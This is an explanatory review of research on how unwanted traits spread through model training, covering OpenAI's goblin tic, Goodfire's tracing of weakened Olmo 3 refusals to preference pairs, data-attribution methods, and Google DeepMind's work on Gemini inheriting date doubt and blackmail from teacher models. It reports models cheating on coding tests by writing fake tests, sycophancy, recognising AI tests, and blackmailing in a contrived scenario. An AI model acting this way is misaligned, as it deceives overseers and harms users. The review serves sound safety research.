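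This still didn't explain why goblins appeared in ordinary answers. OpenAI tracked mentions of goblins during training with and without the Nerdy prompt, and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases, so the habit was not confined to the prompt. Because equal proportional growth doesn't change the ratio between the two groups, a habit can spread to every kind of answer and still look like a problem with one personality.

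These results are good evidence that the Nerdy reward spread the habit, but OpenAI does not report training a second copy of the model without that reward, which would have tested this directly. OpenAI's account also explains the habit's growth better than its origin, which the company says may predate GPT-5.1. Commenters on *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a blog post written just before OpenAI's explanation, pointed out that programmers and engineers have long blamed gremlins and similar creatures for mysterious faults. The models could have picked up the metaphor from programmers' and engineers' writing.

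### How rewarded answers became training data

OpenAI describes a loop in which the reward favours playful answers, some of which contain the word "goblin". Training makes these answers more likely, so the word appears in more of the next rollouts. Developers then reuse some rollouts as supervised fine-tuning examples, which makes the model even more likely to produce the word.

Reusing rollouts can carry a habit beyond the training run that rewarded it. The Nerdy reward applied only with the Nerdy prompt, but a developer can put a saved answer into the training data for other prompts or for a later model. (A later section covers traits that Google's Gemini inherits from the models that wrote its training data.) OpenAI searched the SFT data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin", but it does not say how much of the spread came from reused answers and how much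 came directly from the reward.

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled experiment inspired by the goblin case. They fine-tuned small open models on thousands of answers that mentioned goblins, all with the same system prompt, and then tested the models with other prompts. They repeated this with sycophancy (telling users that their wrong answers were right) and with code that passed the visible tests without solving the problem.

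In one version, they trained each behaviour only with a particular prompt, such as a persona. In another, they first trained the same behaviour with the default prompt, which has no added instructions:

| Behaviour | One prompt only: rate with that prompt | One prompt only: rate with others | Default prompt first: rate with the later prompt | Default prompt first: rate with others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
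| Mentioning goblins | 63.8% | 0.4% | 72.8% | 68.0% |
| Sycophancy | 67.1% | 46.1% | 77.5% | 70.8% |
| Cheating on coding tests | 78.0% | 27.0% | 76.8% | 71.0% |

The goblin habit almost never spread from the prompt used in later training to other prompts unless the model had already learned it under the default prompt. After the default training alone, goblins appeared in 46.4% of answers with other prompts, and the later training raised that by about 22 percentage points.

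If goblin answers were already in OpenAI's general SFT data, they could have made it easier for the Nerdy reward to affect other contexts. But this experiment used only SFT, and reinforcement learning can spread a behaviour without any reused answers. In a separate experiment, Zhao and colleagues rewarded the model Qwen3-4B for solving coding problems, but a flaw in the reward let it earn full marks by writing its own fake test. The training prompt described an expert programmer. After training, the model cheated in 49.8% of its answers with that prompt and in 53.6% with a prompt that told it not to cheat. Reused answers and reinforcement learning are therefore both plausible explanations for how the goblins spread, and OpenAI's evidence can't show which mattered more.

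How far a habit spreads also depends on the prompt used in training. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned 120 models and measured how far each training prompt shifted the model's internal activity from its default state. The larger the shift, the more the habit tended to stay confined to that prompt (the correlation was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B). They caution that the size of the shift can help rank prompts by how well they will contain a habit, but it doesn't predict how far a given habit will spread.

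### Where the line failed

OpenAI applied the reward to only one personality, Nerdy, which might have contained the habit, but it spread beyond that personality during training. In March 2026 the company retired Nerdy, removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of its training data. Mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking then fell, as one would expect, since Nerdy had been responsible for two-thirds of them. But retiring a personality only takes its prompt out of use and doesn't remove the habit the model has learned.

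OpenAI had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but even without that prompt it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. Staff testing it in Codex noticed immediately, and OpenAI added an instruction not to mention them. According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, the instruction became public when OpenAI posted a Codex file online that contained it twice. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which also covered raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and any other creature that wasn't clearly relevant.

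The instruction suppresses the habit without removing it from the weights, and OpenAI published a command for running Codex without the instruction. LM Arena, a service that lets people compare models, used no such instruction. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* reports that LM Arena posted a chart from its own traffic confirming that GPT models used the creature words. The chart is outside evidence of the habit, but it doesn't show the cause.

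Instructions may also suppress a trained behaviour only partly. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to accept every harmful request, a system prompt telling it to refuse them reduced its acceptance rate only to 26.2%. The original model accepted none, with or without that prompt.

They also tested a way to keep a habit within its intended context. It adds a penalty during training:

total loss = error on the training examples + change in the model's answers under the default prompt

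Training reduces this total, so the model can learn the new behaviour but is penalised if its ordinary answers change. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to mention goblins with the prompt "You are a helpful assistant". Without the penalty, it mentioned them in 56.0% of answers with that prompt and 39.4% with other prompts. With the penalty, the rates were 61.0% and 4.5%. In the coding experiment, a similar penalty cut cheating to at most 0.2% under all four prompts tested, including the one used in training, and kept most of the gain in accuracy.

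A developer can use this method without knowing in advance which habit will spread, which would have been useful in OpenAI's case. But it preserves the starting model's habits along with its other behaviour. It would have made a model that already talked about goblins in ordinary answers more likely to keep doing so.

### Goblins, frogs and habits without a marker word

OpenAI could trace the goblin habit by searching for the word "goblin" to count mentions in each release, compare personalities, sort rollouts and find examples in the SFT data. Most outsiders could test only the finished models. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* tried several short prompts and found little. Five GPT models, asked without a system prompt what they would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure, mentioned goblins in only 2 of 50 answers. The article took the results as evidence against a quirk of training from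 human feedback. But most of its tests asked for a single word, which left no room for a metaphor, and none used the Nerdy prompt.

A searchable word is less useful for deciding what to delete. After finding "goblin" and "gremlin" in the SFT data, OpenAI identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as further tics, but most uses of "frog" turned out to be legitimate. Deleting every example containing "frog" would remove mostly good data, such as answers about biology or children's stories, while leaving the word out of the filter would let the few unwanted uses through. If the model has learned a general habit of making whimsical comparisons, it might also start using creatures that aren't on the word list.

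For this reason, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, recommend two separate measures: the share of answers that contain a phrase, and the share in which a reader judges it to be out of place. The difference can be large. Suppose that half of the original goblin mentions were legitimate and that their number stayed the same when the total rose by 175%. For every 100 mentions before, there would be 275 afterwards:

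out-of-place mentions before: 100 − 50 = 50

out-of-place mentions after: 275 − 50 = 225

The unwanted mentions would then have risen by 350%, twice the published increase. A person or another model would have to read the answers to find the real figure.

Some habits don't show up in word counts. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked GPT-5.5 to draw a unicorn out of text characters and got something that looked more like a goblin, The Decoder reported. It may just have been a bad drawing, but a search for the word "goblin" would have missed it either way. *the goblins are the paperclips*, a forum essay on the case, argues that most unintended habits produced by a reward will be harder to see, such as a preference for certain formatting or a change in how often a model uses its tools or how well its confidence matches its accuracy.

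OpenAI had already encountered such a trait in 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made the model too eager to validate its users. Wu and colleagues report that neither standard evaluations nor user preference signals revealed the problem, and that the company had to withdraw the update. Counting compliments would not have been enough to detect it, because praise can be deserved and a model can endorse a false belief without praising the user.

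Testing for sycophancy, by contrast, requires questions where the tester knows that the user is wrong. Zhao and colleagues used arithmetic problems in which the user proposed an incorrect greatest common divisor. That test works for arithmetic but is little help in detecting flattery in advice about a business plan or a quarrel, so a developer would need different tests for different contexts. Finding the cause would also be harder, because a developer couldn't search for the relevant rollouts or SFT examples. They would have to judge each one or estimate its effect on the model, an approach covered in the next section.

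Such a trait may also spread more easily than a word. In the experiment with one training prompt, sycophancy appeared in 46.1% of answers with other prompts, and goblins in 0.4%. Some of the sycophancy may predate the training, whereas a model is unlikely to mention goblins unless it has learned to.

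## Tracing weaker refusals in Olmo 3 to single training examples

In 2026 the interpretability company Goodfire traced a drop in Olmo 3's refusals of dangerous requests to particular examples in the model's training data. There was no word like "goblin" to search for, but Goodfire could trace the change because the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) had published the data, the training recipes and the checkpoints (copies of the model saved between training stages).

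The change came from preference tuning, the stage of Olmo 3's training between SFT and reinforcement learning. Each training example pairs a preferred answer with a rejected answer to the same prompt, and training makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Olmo 3's preference dataset, Dolci, has about 260,000 such pairs. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) reports that this stage raised Olmo 3.1 32B's average score on 17 reasoning tests from 58.8% to 69.8%, but also raised its share of harmful answers on a set of safety tests from 9.0% to 14.3%.

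Some of the pairs rewarded compliance. In one example from Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, the prompt describes a fictional world without ethics and asks the model, in the role of a rogue AI, to find a dealer for a certain substance. The preferred answer complies and the rejected one refuses.

The way Ai2 built the dataset may explain such pairs. Ai2 built part of it with delta learning, which takes the preferred answer from a larger model and the rejected one from a smaller model, according to the slides in RLHF Book's *From research to practice*. If the larger model complied with a harmful request and the smaller one refused, the pair would teach compliance even though nobody had judged the refusal to be worse. Bhalla and colleagues did not test this explanation.

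### Predicting the change before training

Goodfire calls its method predictive data debugging. For this part of the work, the team trained Llama 3.1 8B on Olmo 3's post-training data instead of using Olmo 3 itself. The main version of the method has five steps:

1. Take the model as it is before preference tuning and train a sparse autoencoder on its internal activity. This tool splits the activity into thousands of features, each of which ideally responds to one concept, such as a refusal or a web link.
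2. Run both answers of every pair through the model and record which features are active.
3. Group features that tend to occur together (814 clusters), and sort the pairs into 512 groups by what their answers are about. The sorting ignores which answer was preferred, since using that information would build the result into the groups.
4. For each group of pairs, calculate how much more often a cluster's features appear in the preferred answers than in the rejected ones. Then subtract the same difference for the rest of the dataset.
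5. Discard any effect that points in opposite directions in two halves of the data, and read the examples behind the largest remaining effects.

Suppose that in a group of crime stories, refusal features appear in 10% of preferred answers and 40% of rejected ones, compared with 20% and 25% in the rest of the data:

difference in crime stories: 10 − 40 = −30

difference elsewhere: 20 − 25 = −5

score: −30 − (−5) = −25

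The negative score predicts that training will make refusals rarer in answers to such stories.

The team then ran the preference tuning and compared the model's answers before and after. The predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in how much the feature clusters changed (R² = 0.9). A version of the method that starts from types of prompt accounted for 58%. Many of those types made up only about 0.1% of the data, so their effects were harder to detect.

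The 90% figure describes changes in internal features on prompts taken from Dolci itself, so it doesn't show that the method can forecast how many harmful answers a model will give. The size of a behavior change is hard to predict in general. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) used a different method and correctly predicted that training would increase one model's preference for pandas, but it predicted a rate of 23.2% and the actual rate was 63.4%.

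Goodfire is building its method into a commercial product, so results from other groups are valuable. Sun, Conmy and Engels found in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* that Olmo 3 7B's safety-related values increased during SFT and decreased during preference tuning. Using only the preference data, they predicted the changes in the model's values with a rank correlation of 0.741.

### Removing the pairs that weakened refusals

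To decide which pairs to remove, Bhalla and colleagues compared the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless prompts. They used the average difference as a "refusal direction" and scored each answer by how strongly it pointed that way. They then deleted the 5% of pairs, about 13,000, in which the rejected answer scored highest relative to the preferred one, and repeated the preference tuning.

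They also tried reward shaping, which keeps every pair but uses the refusal scores to make the model learn less from pairs that favour compliance and more from pairs that favour refusal.

| Model | Measure | Before preference tuning | After normal tuning | After deleting 5% of pairs | After reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | Harmful answers | 12.0% | 13.2% | 5.8% | 1.4% |
| Olmo 3 7B | Harmless requests answered | 89.6% | 98.0% | 93.2% | 80.4% |
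| Olmo 3 7B | Reasoning score | 54.1% | 62.9% | 63.3% | 64.0% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Harmful answers | 9.0% | 14.3% | 5.1% | 3.4% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Harmless requests answered | 90.0% | 100% | 97.6% | 96.4% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Reasoning score | 58.8% | 69.8% | 68.8% | 68.9% |

Both methods removed the whole increase in harmful answers and kept most or all of the gain in reasoning. Harmful answers fell below their level before preference tuning, probably because the dataset also contains pairs that teach refusal, and the other pairs now counteracted them less. But some of the extra safety came from refusing more in general. With reward shaping, the 7B model refused about one in five harmless requests, compared with one in ten before preference tuning.

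The results for the 32B model are more convincing, partly because its rate of harmful answers had risen by 5.3 percentage points, compared with only 1.2 for the 7B model. The team also tested only one setting of each method on the 32B model, whereas they tried several on the 7B model and reported the best.

The published comparison doesn't include a run with 5% of the pairs deleted at random. An earlier study of the older OLMo 2 7B, Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, did include random deletion. There, removing 30,000 of 378,000 preference pairs chosen by a similar method cut harmful answers by 63%. (The next section covers swapping the two answers instead of deleting the pair.)

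The team can list the pairs that favour compliance and read each one, but it tested them by deleting thousands at once, so no experiment shows that any one pair made a measurable difference. The comparison also stops before reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show how much of the problem remained in the finished Olmo 3 models.

### Fan fiction and other surprises

In Dolci, the method found preference pairs about fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond and pass gas, and the smell kills the fish. The preferred answer tells the story in detail, and the rejected one declines. A developer would normally test whether a model still refuses harmful requests, but nobody had thought to test for this kind of story.

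The team wrote 100 prompts of this kind and had GPT-5.5 rate the answers for typical elements of the genre on a seven-point scale. The average rose from 3.26 before preference tuning to 3.87 after it. Goodfire describes the tuned model as responding "enthusiastically", but the change seems smaller than that, since the model already wrote such stories to some extent before tuning. Goodfire had seen some similar material in its OLMo 2 study, where crude comic stories, including one about a television character bathing, ranked among the top examples. But the new method picked out the whole cluster without anyone describing it first.

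It also found three other narrow changes, which the team confirmed in Llama 3.1 8B:

| Behaviour | Before preference tuning | After normal tuning | Best result with a fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented web links in answers about sensitive topics | 37 | 412 | 354 |
| Praise for users who ask nonsensical physics questions (rating) | 1.32 | 2.18 | 1.80 |
| Recognising an AI test from its description | 8% | 25% | 23% |
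| Fan-fiction elements (rating) | 3.26 | 3.87 | 3.83 |

A general test can miss a trait. In the physics result, standard sycophancy tests showed little change because the extra flattery was limited to one unusual kind of question.

The fixes worked much less well here than for refusals, and only the reduction in invented links was statistically reliable. Deleting the fan-fiction cluster from the preference data did not help, and the rating afterwards was 3.91. The team then found a much larger cluster of the same stories in the SFT data. Preference tuning had probably strengthened a habit that the model had already learned from those stories.

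To test their fixes on a habit with a known cause, the team also planted goblin talk in about 5% of the SFT and preference data. The model then mentioned goblins in about half of its answers, and the fixes greatly reduced this. But the team had built the goblin detector from examples written for the purpose, so the experiment doesn't test whether they can discover a habit they don't already know about.

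### Estimating the effect of one example

Training data attribution means estimating which training examples caused a behaviour. The most direct method is to delete one example, retrain the model and see what changes, but this would take about 260,000 training runs to cover every pair in Dolci.

Influence functions use a single trained model to estimate how much each training document affected its behavior. Researchers can add up these estimates to see which kinds of text mattered most. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes a project that used influence functions to study where a model's social reasoning comes from.

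The calculation starts from the loss, a number that is high when the model considers an answer unlikely. The gradient of the loss shows how it would change if each of the model's weights increased slightly. The estimated effect of deleting training example i is

change in test loss ≈ (1/n) × g_testᵀ H⁻¹ g_i

Here n is the number of training examples, g_i is the gradient of the loss on example i, and g_test is the gradient of the loss on the answer under investigation. H is the curvature of the training loss, which describes how strongly the rest of the data holds the weights in place. Deleting example i moves the weights slightly in the direction H⁻¹g_i. If this makes the answer less likely, the result is positive, meaning that training on the example had made the answer more likely.

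For a model with just one weight, suppose that g_test = 3, g_i = 2, H = 4 and n = 10,000:

(1 / 10,000) × 3 × 2 / 4 = 0.00015

Doubling the curvature would halve the effect.

For a model with 7 billion weights, H is a table of 49 quintillion numbers, so researchers approximate it. The formula also assumes that training continues until the loss can't easily fall further, but developers of large models usually stop earlier.

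In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee tested one of these approximations, EK-FAC, in a case where they knew the cause. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which can train a model to give harmful answers to unrelated questions, with 6,000 ordinary conversations. They used each attribution method to choose 6,000 examples to delete, then retrained the model.

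| How the examples were chosen | Risky examples deleted | Harmful answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 0% | 18.72% |
| At random | 50.3% | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.15% |
| Comparing internal activity before and after training | 67.6% | 6.14% |
| Probe (a classifier that reads internal activity) | 76.4% | 2.65% |
| Another AI model reading the examples | 97.3% | 0.00% |

EK-FAC did only slightly better than random deletion. In Goodfire's OLMo 2 study, a different gradient-based method did better than the probe when the team deleted the smallest number of pairs, but worse when it deleted 30,000. The gradient-based method cost about $320 to run, compared with $30 for the finished probe and $500 for an AI judge. Each comparison covered only one behaviour, so they don't establish how accurate influence functions are in large models. They do suggest that for removing a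 known bad behaviour, checking what the examples contain works at least as well as estimating their effects from gradients.

### When many examples teach the same thing

In the financial advice test, EK-FAC found 71% of the risky examples, but deleting them reduced harmful answers by only 35% because the remaining examples were enough to produce most of the behaviour.

An extreme case shows why this is a problem for attribution. Suppose that a dataset contains 10,000 similar examples and that any 100 of them are enough to teach a behaviour:

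delete 1: 9,999 remain, and the behaviour stays

delete 9,900: 100 remain, and the behaviour stays

delete 9,901: 99 remain, and the behaviour disappears

Suppose a group of 10,000 training examples causes a behaviour, but any 100 of them would be enough to produce it. Deleting any single example changes nothing, so the individual effects add up to zero even though the group is the whole cause. Influence functions have the same weakness because they estimate the effect of deleting one example while the others stay. A filter that caught 98% of the group would still leave 200 examples, twice as many as needed to produce the behaviour. Real behaviours usually fade more gradually, but near-complete removal may still be necessary.

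Rosser and Lee ran into a similar problem with Olmo 3's data. They fine-tuned the midtrained 7B model on about 25,000 SFT examples and studied seven behaviours, including using bold text and telling users that their feelings are valid. For most behaviours, deleting the 10% of examples that a method ranked highest worked no better than deleting 10% at random. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained a phrase like "your feelings are valid", yet the model kept saying it. Removing bold formatting from all the training text did not make the model use bold less often either.

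Training on coding problems alone also produced most of these behaviours. Rosser and Lee suspect the model had already learned them during midtraining as part of how an assistant talks, and that almost any assistant training brings them out. Filtering worked somewhat better when they started from a checkpoint saved before midtraining, which supports this explanation. Their training run was much smaller than Ai2's, so the results of a full run might differ.

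Refusal was the main exception. It did not increase after training on coding problems alone, and deleting the examples linked to it made it less common. When Rosser and Lee added those examples to the coding data, refusals returned. Adding examples is a useful test when many are similar, because it can show that a group is enough to cause a behaviour even if deleting that group would change nothing.

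Goodfire's main success therefore involved a behaviour that is unusually easy to filter. Scoring whole clusters partly avoids the problem of similar examples, but only within the dataset being searched, as the fan fiction in the SFT data shows.

### What outsiders can't trace in closed models

Leon Bergen, one of the Goodfire paper's main authors, told Ai2 that with Olmo "we didn't have to guess which parts of the pipeline contributed" to an effect. The team could change one part, retrain the model and compare the result with Ai2's official checkpoints. Other researchers have used the same models to study different traits, including sycophancy in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026).

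Companies that sell access to closed models publish almost none of what this kind of tracing requires. Outsiders need the checkpoints from before and after preference tuning to tell whether that stage weakened a model's refusals, the preference pairs to read and delete examples, and the weights to calculate features or gradients. Many developers of open models publish only the weights, which lets outsiders search the models for traits (covered in a later section) but not identify the examples responsible.

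Outsiders can still ask two versions of a closed model the same questions and show that the newer one refuses less, but they can't determine whether the preference data, another training stage or a new system prompt caused the change. The model's developer could run Goodfire's analysis, but nobody else could check the result.

It is also unclear how common this problem is in commercial training data. Bhalla and colleagues found an even larger increase in harmful answers, from 7.4% to 19.7%, in a 70-billion-parameter model trained on a different preference dataset, but that dataset also came from Ai2.

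## Traits that Gemini inherits from the models that wrote its training data

In June 2026, Google published some results from experiments on its closed Gemini models that outsiders can't run. Josh Engels and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, investigated why filtering supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data often fails to remove unwanted behaviour. They studied two odd traits in Gemini, doubting that the year is 2026 and blackmailing people in a contrived test, and traced both largely to the models that write its training answers. Replacing a few hundred of those answers with answers from another model largely removed each trait, but deleting the same examples did almost nothing.

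### Why the team looked at fine-tuning

In the preceding post in the series, Google DeepMind compared the released versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that had gone through only pretraining and SFT. The tests measured how the models handled ethical dilemmas, how often they refused harmless requests or answered harmful ones, and how often they cheated on a programming task timed by a script they couldn't edit. The team also compared the versions' answers to 50,000 anonymised prompts from real users. The results for the two versions of each model were "remarkably similar".

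Most of Gemini's safety-related behaviour therefore seems to be in place by the end of SFT. The team did not expect this and warns that it may not hold for other companies' models or later versions of Gemini. The goblins in OpenAI's models, for example, spread because of a reward used in RL.

Some of Gemini's traits may still have begun in RL and then reached later models through reused answers, as the goblins may have done. Engels and Nanda see a possible benefit in this, because a developer who gets a good habit into one model could more easily pass it on to later ones.

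They studied three traits that Gemini has after SFT and some other models lack:

| Trait | Test | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Negative emotion | Tell the model again and again that it is wrong | Average intensity of the emotion in its answers, from 0 to 10 |
| Date doubt | Ask for summaries of documents dated 2026 (800 prompts) | Share of answers that question whether it is really 2026 |
| Blackmail | Put the model in a fictional situation where it could blackmail someone | Share of runs in which it does |

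Another model did the scoring. The date score includes doubts that appear only in the tested model's written reasoning. The emotion score measures the wording of the answers, not whether the tested model feels anything.

### Comparing two training pipelines

After SFT, Gemini 3 Flash had all three traits and Olmo 3 had none of them. But the two models differ in their pretraining, in the prompts used for SFT and in the answers to those prompts. Google DeepMind separated these causes by starting from Gemini's pipeline and substituting parts of Olmo's:

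1. Train the pretrained Flash model on Olmo's prompts and Olmo's answers. If a trait survives, it probably comes from pretraining.
2. Train the same Flash model on the same prompts, but with answers from a Gemini model. If a trait that disappeared in step 1 comes back, the answers are the cause.
3. Mix the two sets of answers to find out which ones matter.

The team drew 10,000 random prompts from Olmo 3's SFT data, where the published answers came from two Chinese reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. The team then collected one new answer to each prompt from each of three other models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the Chinese models Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1. This produced four training sets with the same prompts but answers from different models.

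Whether Flash doubted the date and blackmailed depended on which model wrote its training data. Both traits persisted when it trained on Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers but not when it trained on Olmo's. The Kimi and GLM versions fit the same pattern, since students scored higher on a trait when their teacher did. But students doubted the date less than their teachers and blackmailed more, so they weren't simply copying the teacher's rate.

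Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when the team switched to Olmo's prompts, and which model wrote the answers then made little difference. Something about Gemini's own SFT prompts, or the answers to them, probably encourages it. Pretraining seems to contribute too, because Flash still expressed more negative emotion than Olmo when both had trained on Olmo's data. The team did not investigate this trait further.

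Olmo did not resort to blackmail, but it may not have been capable enough to, since its written reasoning almost never identified blackmail as an option. This matters less for the main comparison, because every student there was a Flash model. The Flash model trained on Olmo's answers identified the opportunity slightly less often than the other versions, but it was the least likely to blackmail when it did identify it.

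### Why replacing answers works when deleting them fails

The team next mixed Gemini's and Olmo's answers at random. Doubt about the date rose steadily with the share of Gemini answers. The blackmail results were noisier, but it seemed to take fewer Gemini answers to produce blackmail.

The team then looked for prompts that might matter. Gemini's or Olmo's answer mentioned a date in 734 of the 10,000 cases and involved role-play in 540. The team replaced or deleted these groups and retrained the model each time. The table gives the results for date doubt using the 734 date prompts. The results for blackmail using the 540 role-play prompts followed the same pattern.

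| Chosen prompts | All other prompts | Trait after training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's answers | Gemini's answers | Present |
| Olmo's answers | Gemini's answers | Largely gone |
| Deleted | Gemini's answers | Almost unchanged |
| Gemini's answers | Olmo's answers | Present |
| Deleted | Olmo's answers | Still largely absent |

The second and third rows seem to contradict each other. Both training sets contain the same 9,266 Gemini answers to the other prompts and none of Gemini's answers to the date prompts. The only difference is that one also has 734 answers from Olmo.

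Those answers must therefore help determine how the model treats dates. They give it examples of treating a date without suspicion. After they are deleted, the model has no examples either way and seems to infer how to treat dates from the rest of Gemini's answers. Google DeepMind describes this as neighbouring behaviour leaking in to fill the gap.

A simple sum shows how all five results can be true together. Suppose that Gemini's date answers push the model towards doubt with a strength of 4 and its other answers with a strength of 3. Olmo's answers push equally hard the other way, and the trait appears when the total is above zero:

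all answers from Gemini: 4 + 3 = 7

date answers replaced: −4 + 3 = −1

date prompts deleted: 0 + 3 = 3

only the date answers from Gemini: 4 − 3 = 1

date prompts deleted, the rest from Olmo: 0 − 3 = −3

These strengths are invented, and a real trait would fade gradually instead of switching off at zero. But the sum shows why the infected part of the data is hard to define. It could mean the examples that can produce the trait, which include the 734 date answers. It could also mean everything a developer would have to delete to remove the trait, which adds an unknown portion of the other 9,266 answers. A filter that looks for dates would miss those because they don't mention dates.

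Training data attribution based on deletion could therefore give the date answers a low score, even though replacing them largely removes the trait.

Deleting the preference pairs that weakened Olmo 3's refusals did work, but the remaining data still included pairs that taught refusal. In the Gemini experiment, all the remaining answers came from the teacher with the trait. In preference tuning, a developer can also swap a pair's preferred and rejected answers instead of deleting the pair, so that a pair that rewarded compliance now rewards refusal.

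Blackmail is even harder to isolate than date doubt. The team tested three more groups: 210 prompts that Gemini or Olmo had refused, 2,327 where one of them said it might be in a simulation, and 89 refused prompts from a safety dataset called WildGuardMix. None of these affected date doubt more than their size would predict, but nearly all the changes affected blackmail. Using Gemini's answers for only the 89 WildGuardMix prompts, less than 1% of the data, made blackmail more common. For this reason, the team calls blackmail more "virulent" than date doubt.

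Engels and Nanda think that Gemini blackmails because it tends to role-play, and that a student model that learns the role-playing also learns to blackmail. If so, the test partly measures how readily a model goes along with a fictional plot, and the scores are weaker evidence of what it would do in a real office. The team chose most of the groups by guessing what might matter, so smaller groups that nobody has tried may have the same effect.

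### Seven explanations for the failed filters

Before the experiments, Google DeepMind listed seven reasons why a filter might fail. The results count against several of them, at least for date doubt and blackmail:

| Explanation | After the experiments |
|---|---|
| The filter misses mild examples of the trait | Still possible |
| Subliminal learning, in which a trait passes through unrelated data between models with the same starting weights | Unlikely, because the starting weights differed |
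| The model learns that it is Gemini and imitates what it read about Gemini in pretraining | Weakened, because the three traits behaved differently |
| The model infers from the answers what kind of assistant it is, including traits the filter removed | Still possible |
| The SFT prompts don't cover the test situation, so the model falls back on pretraining | Possible for negative emotion only |
| Some prompts cause strange behaviour even with good answers | Possible for negative emotion only |
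| Pretraining fixed the trait, and no SFT data could change it | Ruled out, because Olmo's answers removed it |

Answers from Kimi and GLM affected Gemini 3 Flash in the same way as answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro. This strengthens the evidence against subliminal learning, because Kimi and GLM come from other companies. Pro and Flash have different starting weights, but they come from the same company and may share much of their pretraining data. The result also counts against the idea that Flash was imitating what it had read about Gemini, since answers from Kimi give it little reason to think it is Gemini.

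That leaves mild examples and inferred character as the main candidates, and they are hard to tell apart. If mild examples are the cause, some of Gemini's other answers contain weak forms of date doubt, perhaps an unnecessary warning that a source may be out of date, and their effects add up. If inferred character is the cause, the model learns what sort of assistant would have written all these answers and behaves like that assistant in general. Date doubt rose steadily in the random mixtures, which the team considers mild evidence for inferred character. But mild examples would also become more common as the share of Gemini answers grew, so the result doesn't favour either explanation.

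The Olmo 3 study by Rosser and Lee, which Engels and Nanda supervised, often supports the second view. Deleting the 25% of SFT examples that looked most responsible for a behaviour rarely reduced it more than deleting 25% at random. Rosser and Lee also took answers from the finished SFT model, cut them off just before a behaviour appeared, and had the midtrained model continue them. Most behaviours appeared in these continuations too, which supports their suspicion that SFT only brings out behaviours the model already had. This can't be the whole explanation for Gemini, because whether the same pretrained model ended up with the traits depended on who wrote the answers it was then trained on.

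Other researchers have found traits that pass between unrelated models and survive filtering, an effect called phantom transfer. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) summarises one such experiment, in which a teacher model told to favour something passed on that preference through a standard instruction dataset, even after the researchers had paraphrased the whole dataset. Sceptics suspect that the filters in this research miss loose associations. For instance, a filter for praise of London might let through a fondness for rain or fish and chips.

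### A trait carried by correct answers to science questions

An experiment from October 2026 used training data with much less harmful content for a filter to miss. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained two versions of a teacher model, Qwen3-32B, one to accept a risk of harming people when this helped it finish a job and the other to avoid such risks. Both versions then answered ordinary science and reasoning questions. Tang and Yen kept only the questions that every version of the teacher could answer correctly, and trained smaller models on the correct answers. The data contained no harmful requests and no refusals.

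The researchers tested the students on management decisions in which one option served the goal and the other avoided a stated risk to people. IBM's Granite-4.1-8B, one of the students, avoided harm in 28.1% of cases after learning from the risk-accepting teacher and in 51.5% after learning from the cautious one. The rates for Qwen2.5-7B were 31.0% and 58.7%. The effect was weaker with teachers made from a Mistral model, and Granite hardly showed it with those teachers. The choice of teacher made no consistent difference to how often the students complied with openly harmful requests, so the students inherited a particular way of weighing risks, not a general loss of safety.

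Tang and Yen then looked for the tokens that passed on the trait. At about 2% of the positions in an answer, the two teachers would have chosen different next tokens, often ordinary words such as "how" or "rather". Skipping those tokens when training the students shrank the gap between Granite's two versions from 23.5 to 9.5 percentage points, and the gap for Qwen2.5-7B from 27.7 to 19.6. Skipping the same number of random tokens made little difference.

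Developers could not easily filter out these tokens, because finding them requires a second version of the teacher with the opposite trait. Even with such a filter, much of the effect remained. Having another model rewrite the answers did not remove the effect, and sometimes added a shift of its own. Later preference tuning made the students more cautious, but those taught by the risk-accepting teacher remained less cautious than those taught by the original model.

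This makes it more plausible that Gemini's answers about other subjects could carry its doubt about the date. The evidence is indirect, because Tang and Yen deliberately gave their teacher models a strong trait, while Gemini's traits appeared unintentionally.

### Repeating the experiment with open models

Outsiders can't rerun Google's training, but a researcher working independently, with some feedback from Engels, repeated parts of the study with public models and released the code and weights. The teacher models answered 20,000 prompts from Olmo 3's supervised fine-tuning data, and each student model came from a different company than its teacher.

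The blackmail result held up well. Gemma 4 31B, one of Google's open models, blackmailed in almost every run of the test. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super did so in 4.7% of runs before training on Gemma's answers and in 25.8% afterwards. The researcher then either deleted the 844 prompts that involved role-play or replaced Gemma's answers to them with answers from Qwen3.5-9B, which rarely blackmails:

role-play prompts deleted: 26.2%

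role-play answers replaced: 8.7%

share of the increase removed by replacement: (25.8 − 8.7) / (25.8 − 4.7) ≈ 81%

A smaller Qwen student trained on the same kind of answers did not pick up the trait, blackmailing in at most 1% of runs. Nemotron had already been trained as an assistant, unlike the pretrained Flash model in Google's experiment.

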